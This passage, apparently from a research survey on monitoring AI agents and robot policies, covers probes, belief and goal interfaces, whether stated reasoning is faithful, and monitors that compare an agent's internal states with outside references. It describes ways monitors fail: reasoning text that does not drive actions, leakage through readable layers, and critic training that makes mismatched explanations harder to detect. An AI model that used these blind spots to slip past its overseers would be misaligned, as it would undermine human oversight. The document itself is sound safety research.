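The agent with the belief interface scored 0.919 on average, against 0.924 for one with an ordinary recurrent summary. When the noise was greater than in training, the agent with the belief interface scored slightly higher than the other, 0.650 against 0.643. Each comparison used three training runs, and the differences are within the spread of the results. An agent with no memory scored 0.909, so the task was a weak test of memory.

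In this experiment, μ and Σ were computed from running statistics of the observations, so their meaning was fairly clear. In the full design, the network computes both from its internal memory and learns them through the reward, so nothing forces μ to estimate any particular fact. The policy has to use μ and Σ, but they may encode whatever earns reward. Xiao also tried training them to match the mean and uncertainty of the ideal belief about the label, which would give both a definite meaning. With this training, return under the greater noise fell from 0.650 to 0.634.

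### Goals as an input

Many agents receive their goal as a separate input g, so one policy, π(a | s, g), can reach many places. Training can use recordings of undirected movement. The algorithm takes a place that the agent reached later in a recording and treats it as the goal of the earlier movement.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how such agents use the description of the goal they are given. They described each goal in a simulated maze by its exact walking distance from 256 landmarks, which in principle is enough information to find the way. In a large maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 30.0 per cent of the time with these distances, 32.2 per cent with a learned approximation of them, and 31.9 per cent with a fixed list of random numbers for each place. The agents apparently used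 the description for little more than identifying the goal.

Adding random codes for the robot's own position raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points, so an explicit state can improve performance. The gains did not carry over to tasks where a robot handles objects.

A monitor can read the goal input exactly, but in this maze the agent usually failed to reach the goal. An agent may also ignore the input. When Grant and colleagues told the robot policy π0.5 not to do a task, it usually did the task anyway. In a maze with many possible goals, an agent can succeed reliably only by using the input, so engineers who want the input to control behaviour should train the agent in scenes that allow several tasks.

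Separate inputs can also distinguish beliefs from goals when the network itself does not. The robot in the straight corridor computed only its displacement from the target, d = g − x, so an experimenter who edited d could not tell whether the belief x or the goal g had changed. If g and x are separate inputs, the experimenter can change either one before the network combines them.

### Beliefs in poker and intents in Diplomacy

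ReBeL, a poker program that Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, plans with a public belief state. That state combines what everyone can see, such as the cards on the table, with a probability for each hand that each player might hold. In two-player Texas Hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands. The program includes probabilities for its own hand because its opponent's best reply depends on what the opponent could infer about it.

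ReBeL learns by playing against itself. It searches ahead from a public belief state and trains a value network on the results. The belief state is the network's only source of information about the players' hands.

After each bet, the program updates the belief with Bayes' rule, using the strategy it has calculated for the player who bet. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand with probability 0.2, and the calculated strategy bets 90 per cent of the time with strong hands and 30 per cent with weak ones. A bet raises the probability of a strong hand to

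(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

If the real opponent bets equally often with weak and strong hands, the correct probability is still 0.2. The program's belief is then readable but false, though the program can still play well. ReBeL aims for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and it uses the belief to calculate that strategy. A monitor would be wrong to treat 0.43 as the program's best estimate of this opponent's hand.

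Cicero, which Meta's researchers published in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Its planning component chooses Cicero's moves and predicts those of the player Cicero is writing to. These moves, called intents, steer a language model that writes the message. The researchers trained the model on messages from human games, each automatically labelled with the moves it seemed to reflect.

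An intent is easy to read because it consists of ordinary game moves, such as "army in Paris to Burgundy". But the language model also receives the board and the conversation, so it can write things that do not follow from the intent. The researchers added filters to remove some bad messages. Cicero also kept planning after sending a message, so a promise could match the intent at the time and still differ from the final move. A monitor therefore needs to compare the intent behind each message with later intents and with the final move.

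### Futures that people can look at

An agent that plans with a world model simulates possible futures, but whether a monitor can simply display them depends on what the planner evaluates. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and good moves, and does not have to reproduce what the agent would observe. People can read the sequence of moves it considers, but the simulated states are unlabelled numbers. They can replay the moves of a board game on a real board, but for an agent moving through a hospital corridor they would need another simulator, which might not make the same mistakes as the agent's model.

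Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents also learn to turn their internal states into images, so engineers can watch a predicted future. But Dreamer uses its simulated futures to train a policy, which then acts without running a new simulation. The images show what the world model predicts, which may not be why the policy chose its action.

In 2017 Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine described a robot arm whose displayed future was much closer to its plan. A person marked a point on an object in the camera image and the place where it should go. The robot's model predicted how the pixels would move under many candidate sequences of actions, and the robot chose the sequence most likely to bring the marked point to its destination. An engineer who looked at the predicted movement saw what the planner had scored. But such a planner considers only the marked points, so the arm may knock over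 a cup on the way.

### Training an agent to use its own reports

A designer can also leave the policy's internal memory as it is and add a readable report of its beliefs, usually by training a decoder to turn the memory into words or labels. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, object that the decoder's output plays no part in choosing the action, so changing the report does not change what the agent does. Like a probe, the decoder shows what the memory contains but not what the agent uses.

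They considered feeding the report back to the agent. At each step, the agent computes its new memory from its old memory mₜ, the new observation xₜ₊₁ and its latest report zₜ:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

This barely helps, because the report comes from the memory and contains no information the agent doesn't already have. Training gives the agent no incentive to use it.

Causal self-talk makes the report useful by removing the memory. At some points in training, the method replaces mₜ with the agent's memory from the start of the episode, m₀, but leaves the report in place:

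m′ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀)

The agent now has to rely on the report for anything it learned earlier in the episode. If the delivery robot loses its memory just after writing "east corridor closed", it can avoid the corridor only by using that report.

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to do this:

- In the reinforcement learning version, the agent really loses its memory, with a 3 per cent chance at each step, and has to earn as much reward as it can from there.
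- In the memory reconstruction version, the agent learns from recordings to rebuild the lost memory, by minimising ‖m′ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖².
- In the policy distillation version, it learns from recordings to choose actions with the same probabilities as it would have done with its memory intact.

The method was tested in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contained a duck with one of four made-up names, such as "dax" or "plork". The agent had to fetch the duck named in its instruction, but could read a duck's name only by entering the room and looking at it. After each attempt the agent returned to the centre and received a new instruction, and there was a 10 per cent chance that the ducks' names would be shuffled. To do well, the agent had to remember which duck was where and notice when this had changed.

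The report listed the room where the agent believed each duck was. Roy and colleagues trained it on the ducks' true locations, then measured two kinds of faithfulness. A report is correlationally faithful if the agent goes to the room listed for the requested duck. It is causally faithful if the agent goes to a different room when an experimenter changes the report.

The ordinary decoder did about as well as causal self-talk on the first measure. It could not succeed on the second, causal faithfulness, because its output was not fed back into the agent. Feeding the report back alone raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance, while all three versions of causal self-talk raised it substantially. The reinforcement learning version did best. Experimenters could also help the agent by using the report to tell it where the ducks were after a shuffle.

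The results were weaker when the report was a sentence about a single duck, such as "The dax is in the blue room". The memory reconstruction version then either failed to make the report causal or disrupted the agent's learning. When the report covered all four ducks, all the agents earned similarly high rewards, so causal self-talk did little to reduce performance.

The test has an important limit for monitoring, because Roy and colleagues also had to reset the agent's memory to make an edited report effective. With its memory intact, the agent could still ignore the report, so in normal operation the report may not be the reason for the agent's action. A monitor that wanted to correct the delivery robot would have to erase the robot's memory and supply a report containing everything it needed. This is practical in a task with four ducks but not in a hospital. Roy and colleagues suggest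 also resetting the memory to more recent points, so that the agent learns to combine a report with what it still remembers.

The method also needs labels for whatever the report describes. As with probes, these labels are harder to get for goals and plans. Roy and colleagues left goals and plans for future work. Robots that write out their reasoning before acting raise the same question of whether the text influences the action.

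### Records of what an agent expected

Explicit records can also help to explain an agent's Q-values, which combine what it expects to happen with what it counts as success. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) shows that the expectation can't always be recovered from the value. In the paper's example, two routes both end in a reward of 2, so the starting position has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expected to take.

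Their solution is to record the expected events while the agent learns. For each state s and action a, the record H(s, a) lists how often the agent expects to encounter every other combination of state and action afterwards, with later encounters counting for less. Whenever learning updates a Q-value, it updates the record in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1ₛ,ₐ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here 1ₛ,ₐ counts the current step, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and α sets the size of the update. If H and Q both start at zero, Q(s, a) is always exactly the sum of the expected encounters, each multiplied by its reward.

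Suppose the delivery robot expects a reward of 1 for a delivery two steps after a left turn. With γ = 0.9, the turn has a value of 0.81 whether the robot expects to deliver to the pharmacy or the laboratory. The record shows the 0.81 under the delivery that the robot expects to make.

The record is most useful when the agent's expectations are wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of games. Its record showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the chance that another card would take it over 21. Simulating the agent's play in the real game would have shown what happened but not this mistaken expectation.

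Unlike a report in causal self-talk, this record does not influence the agent, which acts on Q alone, so a monitor could use it to diagnose the agent's behaviour but not to correct it. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one reviewer asked whether anyone could use the records to change the agent's behaviour, which would be better evidence that they reflected its intent. Another pointed out how much memory the records need. An agent with 1,000 combinations of state and action needs 1,000 Q-values but a million entries in its records. For larger agents, a neural network can approximate the records, but the approximation no longer matches Q exactly.

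### Leakage and missing concepts

A readable layer can carry information beyond what its labels cover, which is called leakage. Suppose the delivery robot's policy receives a single number for the probability that a corridor is closed. The network could learn to output 0.81 when the corridor is closed and empty, and 0.83 when it is closed and a patient is lying on a trolley nearby. The policy could then learn to slow down at 0.83. A person reading either number would conclude only that the corridor was probably closed.

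Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported leakage of this kind in 2021, in image classifiers that must base their answers on a layer of named concepts. Designers can reduce the leakage by passing on only whole categories, such as "open" or "closed", or by training the layer on its labels alone, so that the policy's reward cannot change the layer. They can also test for leakage by swapping two readings that have the same label but come from different situations. If the robot's behaviour changes, the readings contained more than the label. Mini and colleagues' patching experiment, a similar test, showed that the maze network's cheese channels also carried other information.

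Blocking leakage can reduce performance. Roy and colleagues observe that the best representations for a task often differ from the easiest ones to explain. If the policy receives only "open" or "closed", it can no longer slow down for the patient, because no label indicates a patient. Designers often avoid this loss by also giving the policy the camera image, but then the policy can work without using the readable layer.

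A fixed list of concepts is most dangerous when something important is missing from it. Uber's cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they sometimes saw people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software had no way to represent crossing there as a pedestrian's goal. The "other" category could have served as a safeguard because it marked the object as unknown, but the system assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were. A more cautious design would assume that an unknown object might move into the car's path, and would slow the car until it had tracked the object for longer.

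## Robots that state their reasoning before acting

Some robot policies write out their reasoning before they move, so a person can read it without a probe. Researchers call this text an embodied chain of thought. The text helps a monitor only if it is accurate and the robot acts on it.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, taught OpenVLA to do this using 60,000 demonstrations that people had recorded by remote control. The recordings did not include the operators' reasons, so the researchers used other programs to add them:

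1. A vision-language model describes the scene, and an object detector draws a labelled box around each object.
2. A program compares the robot's position with its position four steps later and names the movement, such as "move left".
3. Two more vision models locate the gripper in the image.
4. The language model Gemini receives the instruction, the scene description and the list of movements. It writes a plan, the current subtask at each step, and a short reason for each subtask and movement.

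The policy then learns to produce the text z followed by the motor command a, given the image o and the instruction g. Training minimises

−log π(z | o, g) − log π(a | z, o, g)

In the second term, the command can depend on the text but does not have to, because the policy can still use the image and the instruction directly.

One trace, slightly shortened, comes from a robot that is moving a carrot:

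| Part | Text | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl | goal |
| Plan | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the red bowl, release it | plan |
| Subtask | The robot has grasped the carrot | belief |
| | Move to the red bowl | current step of the plan |
| Move | The red bowl is to the right of the robot | belief |
| | Move right | next movement |

The policy also outputs image coordinates for the gripper and the objects, which are further statements of belief.

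Training with these texts raised the success rate from 44 to 66 per cent on tasks that included unfamiliar objects and instructions. The texts also helped explain failures. When one robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, its text showed that it had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver.

But Gemini wrote the training reasons after seeing which movements followed. The policy therefore learned to give plausible reasons for movements, which may not be the operators' reasons. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a policy could write a plan and then not follow it.

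### Three ways the text can fail

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy actually chooses its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Three kinds of failure are visible from outside, and the delivery robot could show any of them:

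- The text misdescribes the scene. The robot writes that the corridor is open, although the barrier is in view.
- The steps do not follow from one another. The robot writes that the corridor is closed and that it will therefore go in.
- The movement does not carry out the text. The robot writes that it will go around, then turns in.

An incorrect description can still be faithful. The robot that reached for the hammer reported the mistake that misled it, which is what a monitor needs to know. A text can also pass all three checks without having influenced the movement.

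### Whether the movement depends on the text

One way to test whether a robot's stated reasoning influences its actions is to correct the text and see whether the behaviour improves. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict whether a policy's finished text will be correct while the policy is still writing it. If it predicts errors, the model steers the policy towards better words. Another AI model judged the results.

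With the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct texts from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, and the collision rate on 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. With DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the arm's success rate hardly changed (78.9 per cent before and 78.3 after).

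Most of DeepThinkVLA's texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. Without steering, the gripper then made the stated movement in 9.0 per cent of cases, made the opposite movement in 14.9 per cent, and barely moved in the rest. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since the policy writes one text for every ten movements and the arm may still be approaching the object. But after texts that stated an intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

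Karnik and colleagues also replaced the text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded 86 times with its own text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a large effect in the same policy. They named the wrong object in the instruction, which lowered the success rate, then inserted the reasoning that the policy writes when the instruction is right. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Their scenes allowed several tasks, so the policy could identify the goal only from words, and only the inserted reasoning was correct. In the other experiment, the instruction was correct throughout, and the camera showed what the gripper was doing. DeepThinkVLA may therefore use its reasoning text mainly when it lacks better information.

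Results for driving also depend on the comparison. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of texts in four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because a model may react to any change of wording. The remaining change in the car's path was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. However, blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and a small adjustment can be enough to avoid a collision.

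Stated reasoning seems to have more influence on the actions of language model agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When the model was given about 90 per cent of the transplanted reasoning, it favoured the action that reasoning had originally led to in 68.9 per cent of cases. The reasoning may already have named the action by that point, but even when given only the first tenth, the model assigned that action an average probability of about 0.6 or more.

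### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

If a robot's plan is right but its movements are unreliable, it can try several movements in simulation and carry out one that fits the plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built such a system around π0, a predecessor of π0.5. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements, which differ because the policy is partly random.
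3. Each sequence runs in its own copy of the simulator, which supplies the camera images that the policy needs to continue. The sequence ends when the policy is ready to write a new step.
4. The vision-language model GPT-4o compares images from the start and end with the written step, and answers yes or no.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that receives a yes.

The table gives success rates for policies trained on the largest of three datasets:

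| Test | Written plan only | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |

Verification can only choose among the candidates the policy produces. With the smallest dataset, it did not help with new combinations of tasks (18 per cent without verification and 16 per cent with it).

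The average computing time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 milliseconds with ten. A GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, but it covers a whole sequence of movements and runs in the background while other candidates continue.

All the tests took place in simulation, where the forecasts could be exact. After GPT-4o approved a sequence, the researchers set every copy of the simulator to that sequence's final state. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either could be wrong. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object.

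The method makes the movement fit the text even when the text is wrong. If the delivery robot mistakenly writes "go to the storeroom", the verifier will approve a route there. It could also approve a route on which the robot bumps into someone, because it compares only the start and end of the route.

### Training for consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve both the text a driving model writes and the path it plans. The model describes the scene, gives a reason for its next manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre in standard terms such as "yield", and then plans a path. They used labels from Gemini to train a critic, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that two of these outputs are consistent.

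The driving model then learned by reinforcement learning from a reward of roughly the form

R = −E + λ Σ log c(u, v)

where E is the average distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took, c(u, v) is the critic's probability that parts u and v are consistent, and λ sets the weight of consistency. There was also a reward for following the required format. A pair that the critic rates at 0.9 costs about 0.1 before weighting, while a pair rated at 0.1 costs 2.3, so training strongly discourages clear contradictions.

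The researchers trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge:

| Parts that should agree | Trained for path accuracy only | Trained with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and reason | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Reason and manoeuvre | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Reason and path | 59.1% | 71.1% |
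| All five pairs | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The path error was about 4 per cent larger with the critic. A simpler method, which rewarded agreement with expert reasoning, made all five pairs consistent in 57.5 per cent of cases. Much of the improvement therefore did not require Pinocchio.

To test rare situations, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The text and path produced by the model trained with Pinocchio were both appropriate in 7.6 per cent of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold gain is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

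The model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes and its text in 18.2 per cent. Both responded in five scenes. We would expect about four if they had responded independently, so this is weak evidence that the reasoning guided the path. The improvement in the path alone is clearer, since Alpamayo 1.5's path responded in only 15.4 per cent of scenes.

A low consistency score can show that a text is not a full account of an action. If a car's text states that it will slow down and the car speeds up, something other than the stated intention determined its speed. But a perfect score does not show that the text caused the action. Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy could compute its path directly from the camera images and write a matching explanation. Training against a critic could make such explanations harder to detect, because it rewards any text that the critic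 accepts.

Showing that the text is a cause requires an intervention, such as changing "keep lane" to "turn right" and checking whether the planned path turns right. The strictest definition in the paper requires all of the scene's influence on the path to pass through the text. That seems too strict for a practical driving policy, since "turn right" does not specify where the kerb is. A weaker requirement, similar to the one behind causal self-talk, could be used for monitoring, namely that changing a stated belief or goal should change the action accordingly.

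### Beliefs that persist after contrary observations

An agent's text may also report a belief that the agent should have given up. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe language-model agents that do household tasks in text-based simulated worlds. One agent observed a knife on a table, then wrote that it still needed to find a knife and went to search elsewhere. The researchers call this failure to update beliefs "belief inertia".

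They measured beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question q to the agent's history h, such as whether a key was in a box. The measure compares the scores ℓ that the model gives to the two answers, with and without the history:

β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

The second bracket removes any general preference for one answer. If "yes" scores 2 points below "no" with the history and 1 point above it without the history, β is −3, which means the history has pushed the agent towards "no".

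The researchers measured an agent's beliefs in 100 cases where its written reasoning had ignored a new observation. Before acting, the agent had no strong belief on the point in question. After acting, but before the observation arrived, it had formed a confident false belief about the result, which the observation weakened only slightly. The written reasoning seems to have reported this false belief accurately. The researchers chose these cases because the agent had ignored the observation, so the measurements do not show how often this happens.

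Adding a description of the true situation to the history corrected the agents' beliefs and raised their success rates. The agents had already observed this information, but restating it helped them use it. A delivery robot with the same problem might receive a notice that a corridor is closed and still plan as if it were open.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by making the agent write down what it expected its last action to achieve, compare this with what it observed, and rewrite its beliefs. Across three sets of tasks, the success rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when agents were only prompted to do this and by 10.4 points when they were trained to do it. The agents used fewer tokens overall because the short statement of beliefs replaced a long history. Every observation was a sentence, so these results do not show how well the method would work with camera images.

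### Reasoning without words

Writing out its reasoning before acting slows a robot down. Zawalski and colleagues trained a policy that outputs about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for ordinary OpenVLA. They saved time by reusing parts of the text for several steps, but reused text may describe a scene that has since changed. Other designs run a fast controller beneath a slow reasoner.

Another approach replaces the written reasoning with continuous internal states, vectors of numbers that the network passes on without turning into text. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaced about 250 tokens of reasoning with six such vectors and cut the delay by up to 89.3 per cent. The largest saving was over a model more than twice the size, so leaving out the text accounts for only part of it.

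The method starts with a teacher model that reasons in words. A smaller student model learns to produce the vectors, and a language model called the verbalizer learns to turn them into text. Training rewards vectors that make the teacher's better reasoning more probable than its worse reasoning. The student also learns to match the teacher's internal representation of the planned movement.

People can use the verbalizer to read the vectors, but the robot can act without it. The robot's action model takes activations from the student network, not the verbalizer's words, so editing those words would not change the robot's movement. The verbalizer has also learned to imitate the teacher's texts, so it may add plausible details that the vectors do not contain.

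*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) describes a policy that reasons in vectors instead of text, producing at most two before each group of actions. The researchers argue that a written step such as "complete the first subtask" covers too many movements to guide the next one, and that words convey exact positions and motion poorly. During training, a slowly updated copy of the network must also be able to use the vectors to predict the right actions. The researchers call this reasoning verifiable, but the check tests only whether another network can use it, so a person may still be unable to understand it.

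Average success on a simulated test with altered objects, positions and instructions rose from 58 per cent for π0.5 to 64 per cent. The researchers plotted the vectors in a few dimensions to inspect them. In one run, someone threw a pair of green socks from the robot's left to its right while it was reaching for them. The plotted vectors moved from the pattern for runs with socks on the left towards the pattern for runs with socks on the right. An observer could interpret this change only by comparing it with runs in which the socks' position was known.

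A verbalizer could turn a robot's internal states into sentences, and an experimenter could test those sentences by patching the state vectors from one run into another. If the patch changes the sentence from "the socks are on the left" to "the socks are on the right", the arm should change direction too.

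## How a monitor uses the states it reads

Suppose a probe shows that the delivery robot gives the corridor only a 0.1 chance of being closed. That number helps with safety only if something else indicates whether the corridor really is closed, and if someone has decided how large a discrepancy justifies stepping in. At every time step, a monitor therefore repeats the same loop:

1. It reads a state, such as the robot's belief about the corridor, its destination or its planned route.
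2. It compares the reading with a reference from outside the policy and turns the mismatch into a score sₜ.
3. It checks whether the score has reached a threshold h.
4. If it has, the monitor acts, for example by sending a closure notice, correcting the destination or stopping the robot.

Lowering h triggers alarms earlier but also causes more false ones. An accurate alarm can still come too late, for example if it sounds one second before the robot reaches the barrier and the robot needs two seconds to stop.

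### Comparing a belief with an independent sensor

Suppose the hospital has its own closure sensor in the corridor, which is right 85 per cent of the time and makes independent errors. After two "closed" readings, the monitor can estimate the probability of closure as 0.97. The robot's belief is 0.1, so the discrepancy is 0.87. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor raises an alarm and sends the closure notice.

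The monitor could have blocked the turn on the sensor's evidence alone. By also reading the robot's belief, it can tell that the robot doesn't know the corridor is closed, which a notice can correct. It can also avoid intervening when the robot already represents the corridor as closed and is going around.

An agent can be right when it disagrees with a sensor. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the agent learns of the fault, it should ignore the gauge and infer the wind from its other measurements. A monitor that used the jammed gauge as its reference would then raise a false alarm when the agent correctly inferred that there was wind.

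A disagreement between the sensor and the robot's belief shows that one of them is wrong, but not which, so the response should depend on the consequences of a mistake. If the sensor indicates "closed" and the robot believes "open", slowing the robot down delays it by only a few seconds. In the opposite case, the robot takes an unnecessary detour, and the monitor can just log the disagreement. If the sensor and the robot's camera both miss a sheet of clear plastic, the monitor has no disagreement to detect.

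### Comparing the represented task with the ordered task

To check a hospital robot's goal, a monitor can compare the destination it reads from the robot's internal states with the one recorded by the dispatch system. Such a reference is easier to get for a goal than for a belief. However, goals are harder to read, because a probe trained on instructions may detect the instruction the robot was given rather than the destination it is pursuing.

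How much this comparison could help depends on how often robots pursue the wrong task. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used Gemini to classify failures from video. The policy GR00T N1.7 failed in 1,258 of 2,180 runs on one set of simulated tasks. In 37 per cent of the failures it acted on the wrong object, and in another 12 per cent it took the right object to the wrong place. On a real arm, 1 per cent of 254 failures involved the wrong object and none involved the wrong place. More than half were failed grasps, which a check on the task would not catch.

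Errors about the object also appeared early in the simulated runs, so a monitor would have less time to detect them. They appeared after 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for failed grasps and 22 for bad placements.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained a probe on the policy's activations to predict which kind of failure was coming. On new simulated tasks, its top prediction was right 20 to 26 per cent of the time, with each kind of failure weighted equally, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. The right kind was among its top three predictions 56 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for guessing. The probe does not identify which object the policy represents as its target. Even a correct prediction of "wrong object" would not show whether the robot had the wrong goal or a false belief about the object, like the robot that mistook a hammer for a screwdriver.

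### Comparing a planned route with forbidden places

A monitor that can read a robot's route can check it against a list of forbidden places before the robot gets near them. Chung and colleagues express this as the probability of an event within the next L steps,

P(g(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) = 1 for some k from 1 to L | sₜ, aₜ)

where g is 1 if the agent's state and action count as the event, such as entering a forbidden corridor, and 0 otherwise.

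They tested how well such predictions work on four kinds of agent that play Sokoban. For each agent, they trained a separate network to predict what the agent would do over the next five steps. This predictor always received the current board and action. The researchers then measured how much it improved when it also received information from inside the agent:

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Extra information for the predictor |
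|---|---|---|
| MuZero | fixed search procedure in a learned world model | the simulated future it explored most often |
| Thinker | has learned how to use a world model | all its simulated futures and a summary of the search |
| DRC | recurrent network with no built-in planner | hidden state at every tick |
| IMPALA | network that shows no signs of planning | last convolutional layer |

A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. With 50,000 recorded steps of training data, access to MuZero's plan raised accuracy from 40 to 87 per cent. The gain for Thinker was similar. MuZero searches again before every move and can change its plan, so even perfect access to the current plan does not guarantee a correct prediction.

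The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved action predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the activations contained plans or just described the board in a form easier to learn from. Bush and colleagues later found that a DRC network's plans are routes across the board, not lists of actions, which may be why the gain was small.

In a second test, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue square worked like any other and did not affect the reward. Plans from MuZero and Thinker greatly improved these predictions, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help.

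Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA ignored the square because it did not affect their reward. Adding IMPALA's earlier layers helped slightly in a further test, probably because those layers still encoded the colour. MuZero and Thinker had an advantage because the researchers had trained their world models to reproduce the whole board, including details irrelevant to the reward. Standard MuZero training does not require this.

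But the predictor could see the blue square on the board, so it needed only the agent's route from the activations. It may have failed to extract that route from DRC's hidden state. Since DRC stores its routes square by square, a monitor could keep its own list of forbidden squares and check whether the agent plans to visit any of them. The policy then wouldn't need to represent which squares are forbidden.

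### Simulating the agent instead of reading it

A monitor can also run a copy of the policy in a world model to see where the agent goes. Chung and colleagues did this for DRC and IMPALA, using a world model trained alongside each agent. When the world model was accurate, the simulations predicted both actions and visits to the blue square better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans did.

The researchers then made the world model less reliable in three ways. They made it much smaller, and in one example the smaller model moved a box through a wall and lost the blue square. They made the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves, which the model could not anticipate. They also showed the player up to one square from its true position.

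Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than when they were based on simulation. Chung and colleagues explain that an agent can still form and follow a plan when its model is poor, whereas a simulated agent may encounter impossible boards and act in ways it never would in the real game. Neither method was consistently more robust for predicting visits to the blue square, because both are unreliable when the model fails to track the square.

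The researchers read plans only from MuZero and Thinker and ran simulations only of DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference may come from the agents rather than the methods. They also trained only one agent of each kind for the tests with poor models.

Later work suggests that even events that matter to an agent are hard to predict from its activations. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), the agents' internal states were a strong indicator of whether they were low on energy, but only a weak to moderate predictor of whether they would soon consume something or be hit by a threat.

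### Monitoring Q-values

The monitor in *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) has access only to the agent's Q-values, not to its activations or plans. It works with agents that choose from a fixed set of actions and always take the one with the highest Q-value.

The monitor groups situations by dividing each Q-value by a number d and rounding up. With d = 0.2, the delivery robot's values of 0.86 for turning into the corridor and 0.84 for going around both become 5. If the value of turning in fell to 0.67, it would become 4, and the situation would belong to a different group. The monitor records which groups the agent has visited during an episode. A random forest then estimates the probability p of a safety violation from this record by averaging the estimates of many decision trees.

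The monitor also calculates an interval around p,

p ± 1.96 σ/√m

where m is the number of trees and σ is the spread of their estimates. A cautious rule raises the alarm when the top of the interval reaches 50 per cent, and a strict rule waits until the bottom does. The interval measures how far the trees agree, so it can be narrow even when they are all wrong.

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran three tasks for 1,000 episodes each. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart that must not leave its track. In Mountain-Car, it drives an underpowered car up a hill without crossing the left edge. In Highway Driving, it must avoid collisions.

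| Task | Violations caught, cautious rule | False alarms, cautious / strict | Average steps of warning, cautious / strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 / 0 | 105 / 83 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 / 1 | 74 / 51 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 / 38 | 3 / 3 |

In Cart-Pole, the strict rule removed every false alarm and still left plenty of time to act. On the highway, the cautious rule missed 19 collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Some correct alarms came only one step before the collision.

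Highway Driving is the task most like one a robot would face, because the agent can see only nearby traffic. If the agent falsely believes a lane is clear, its Q-values may look normal until just before it crashes.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

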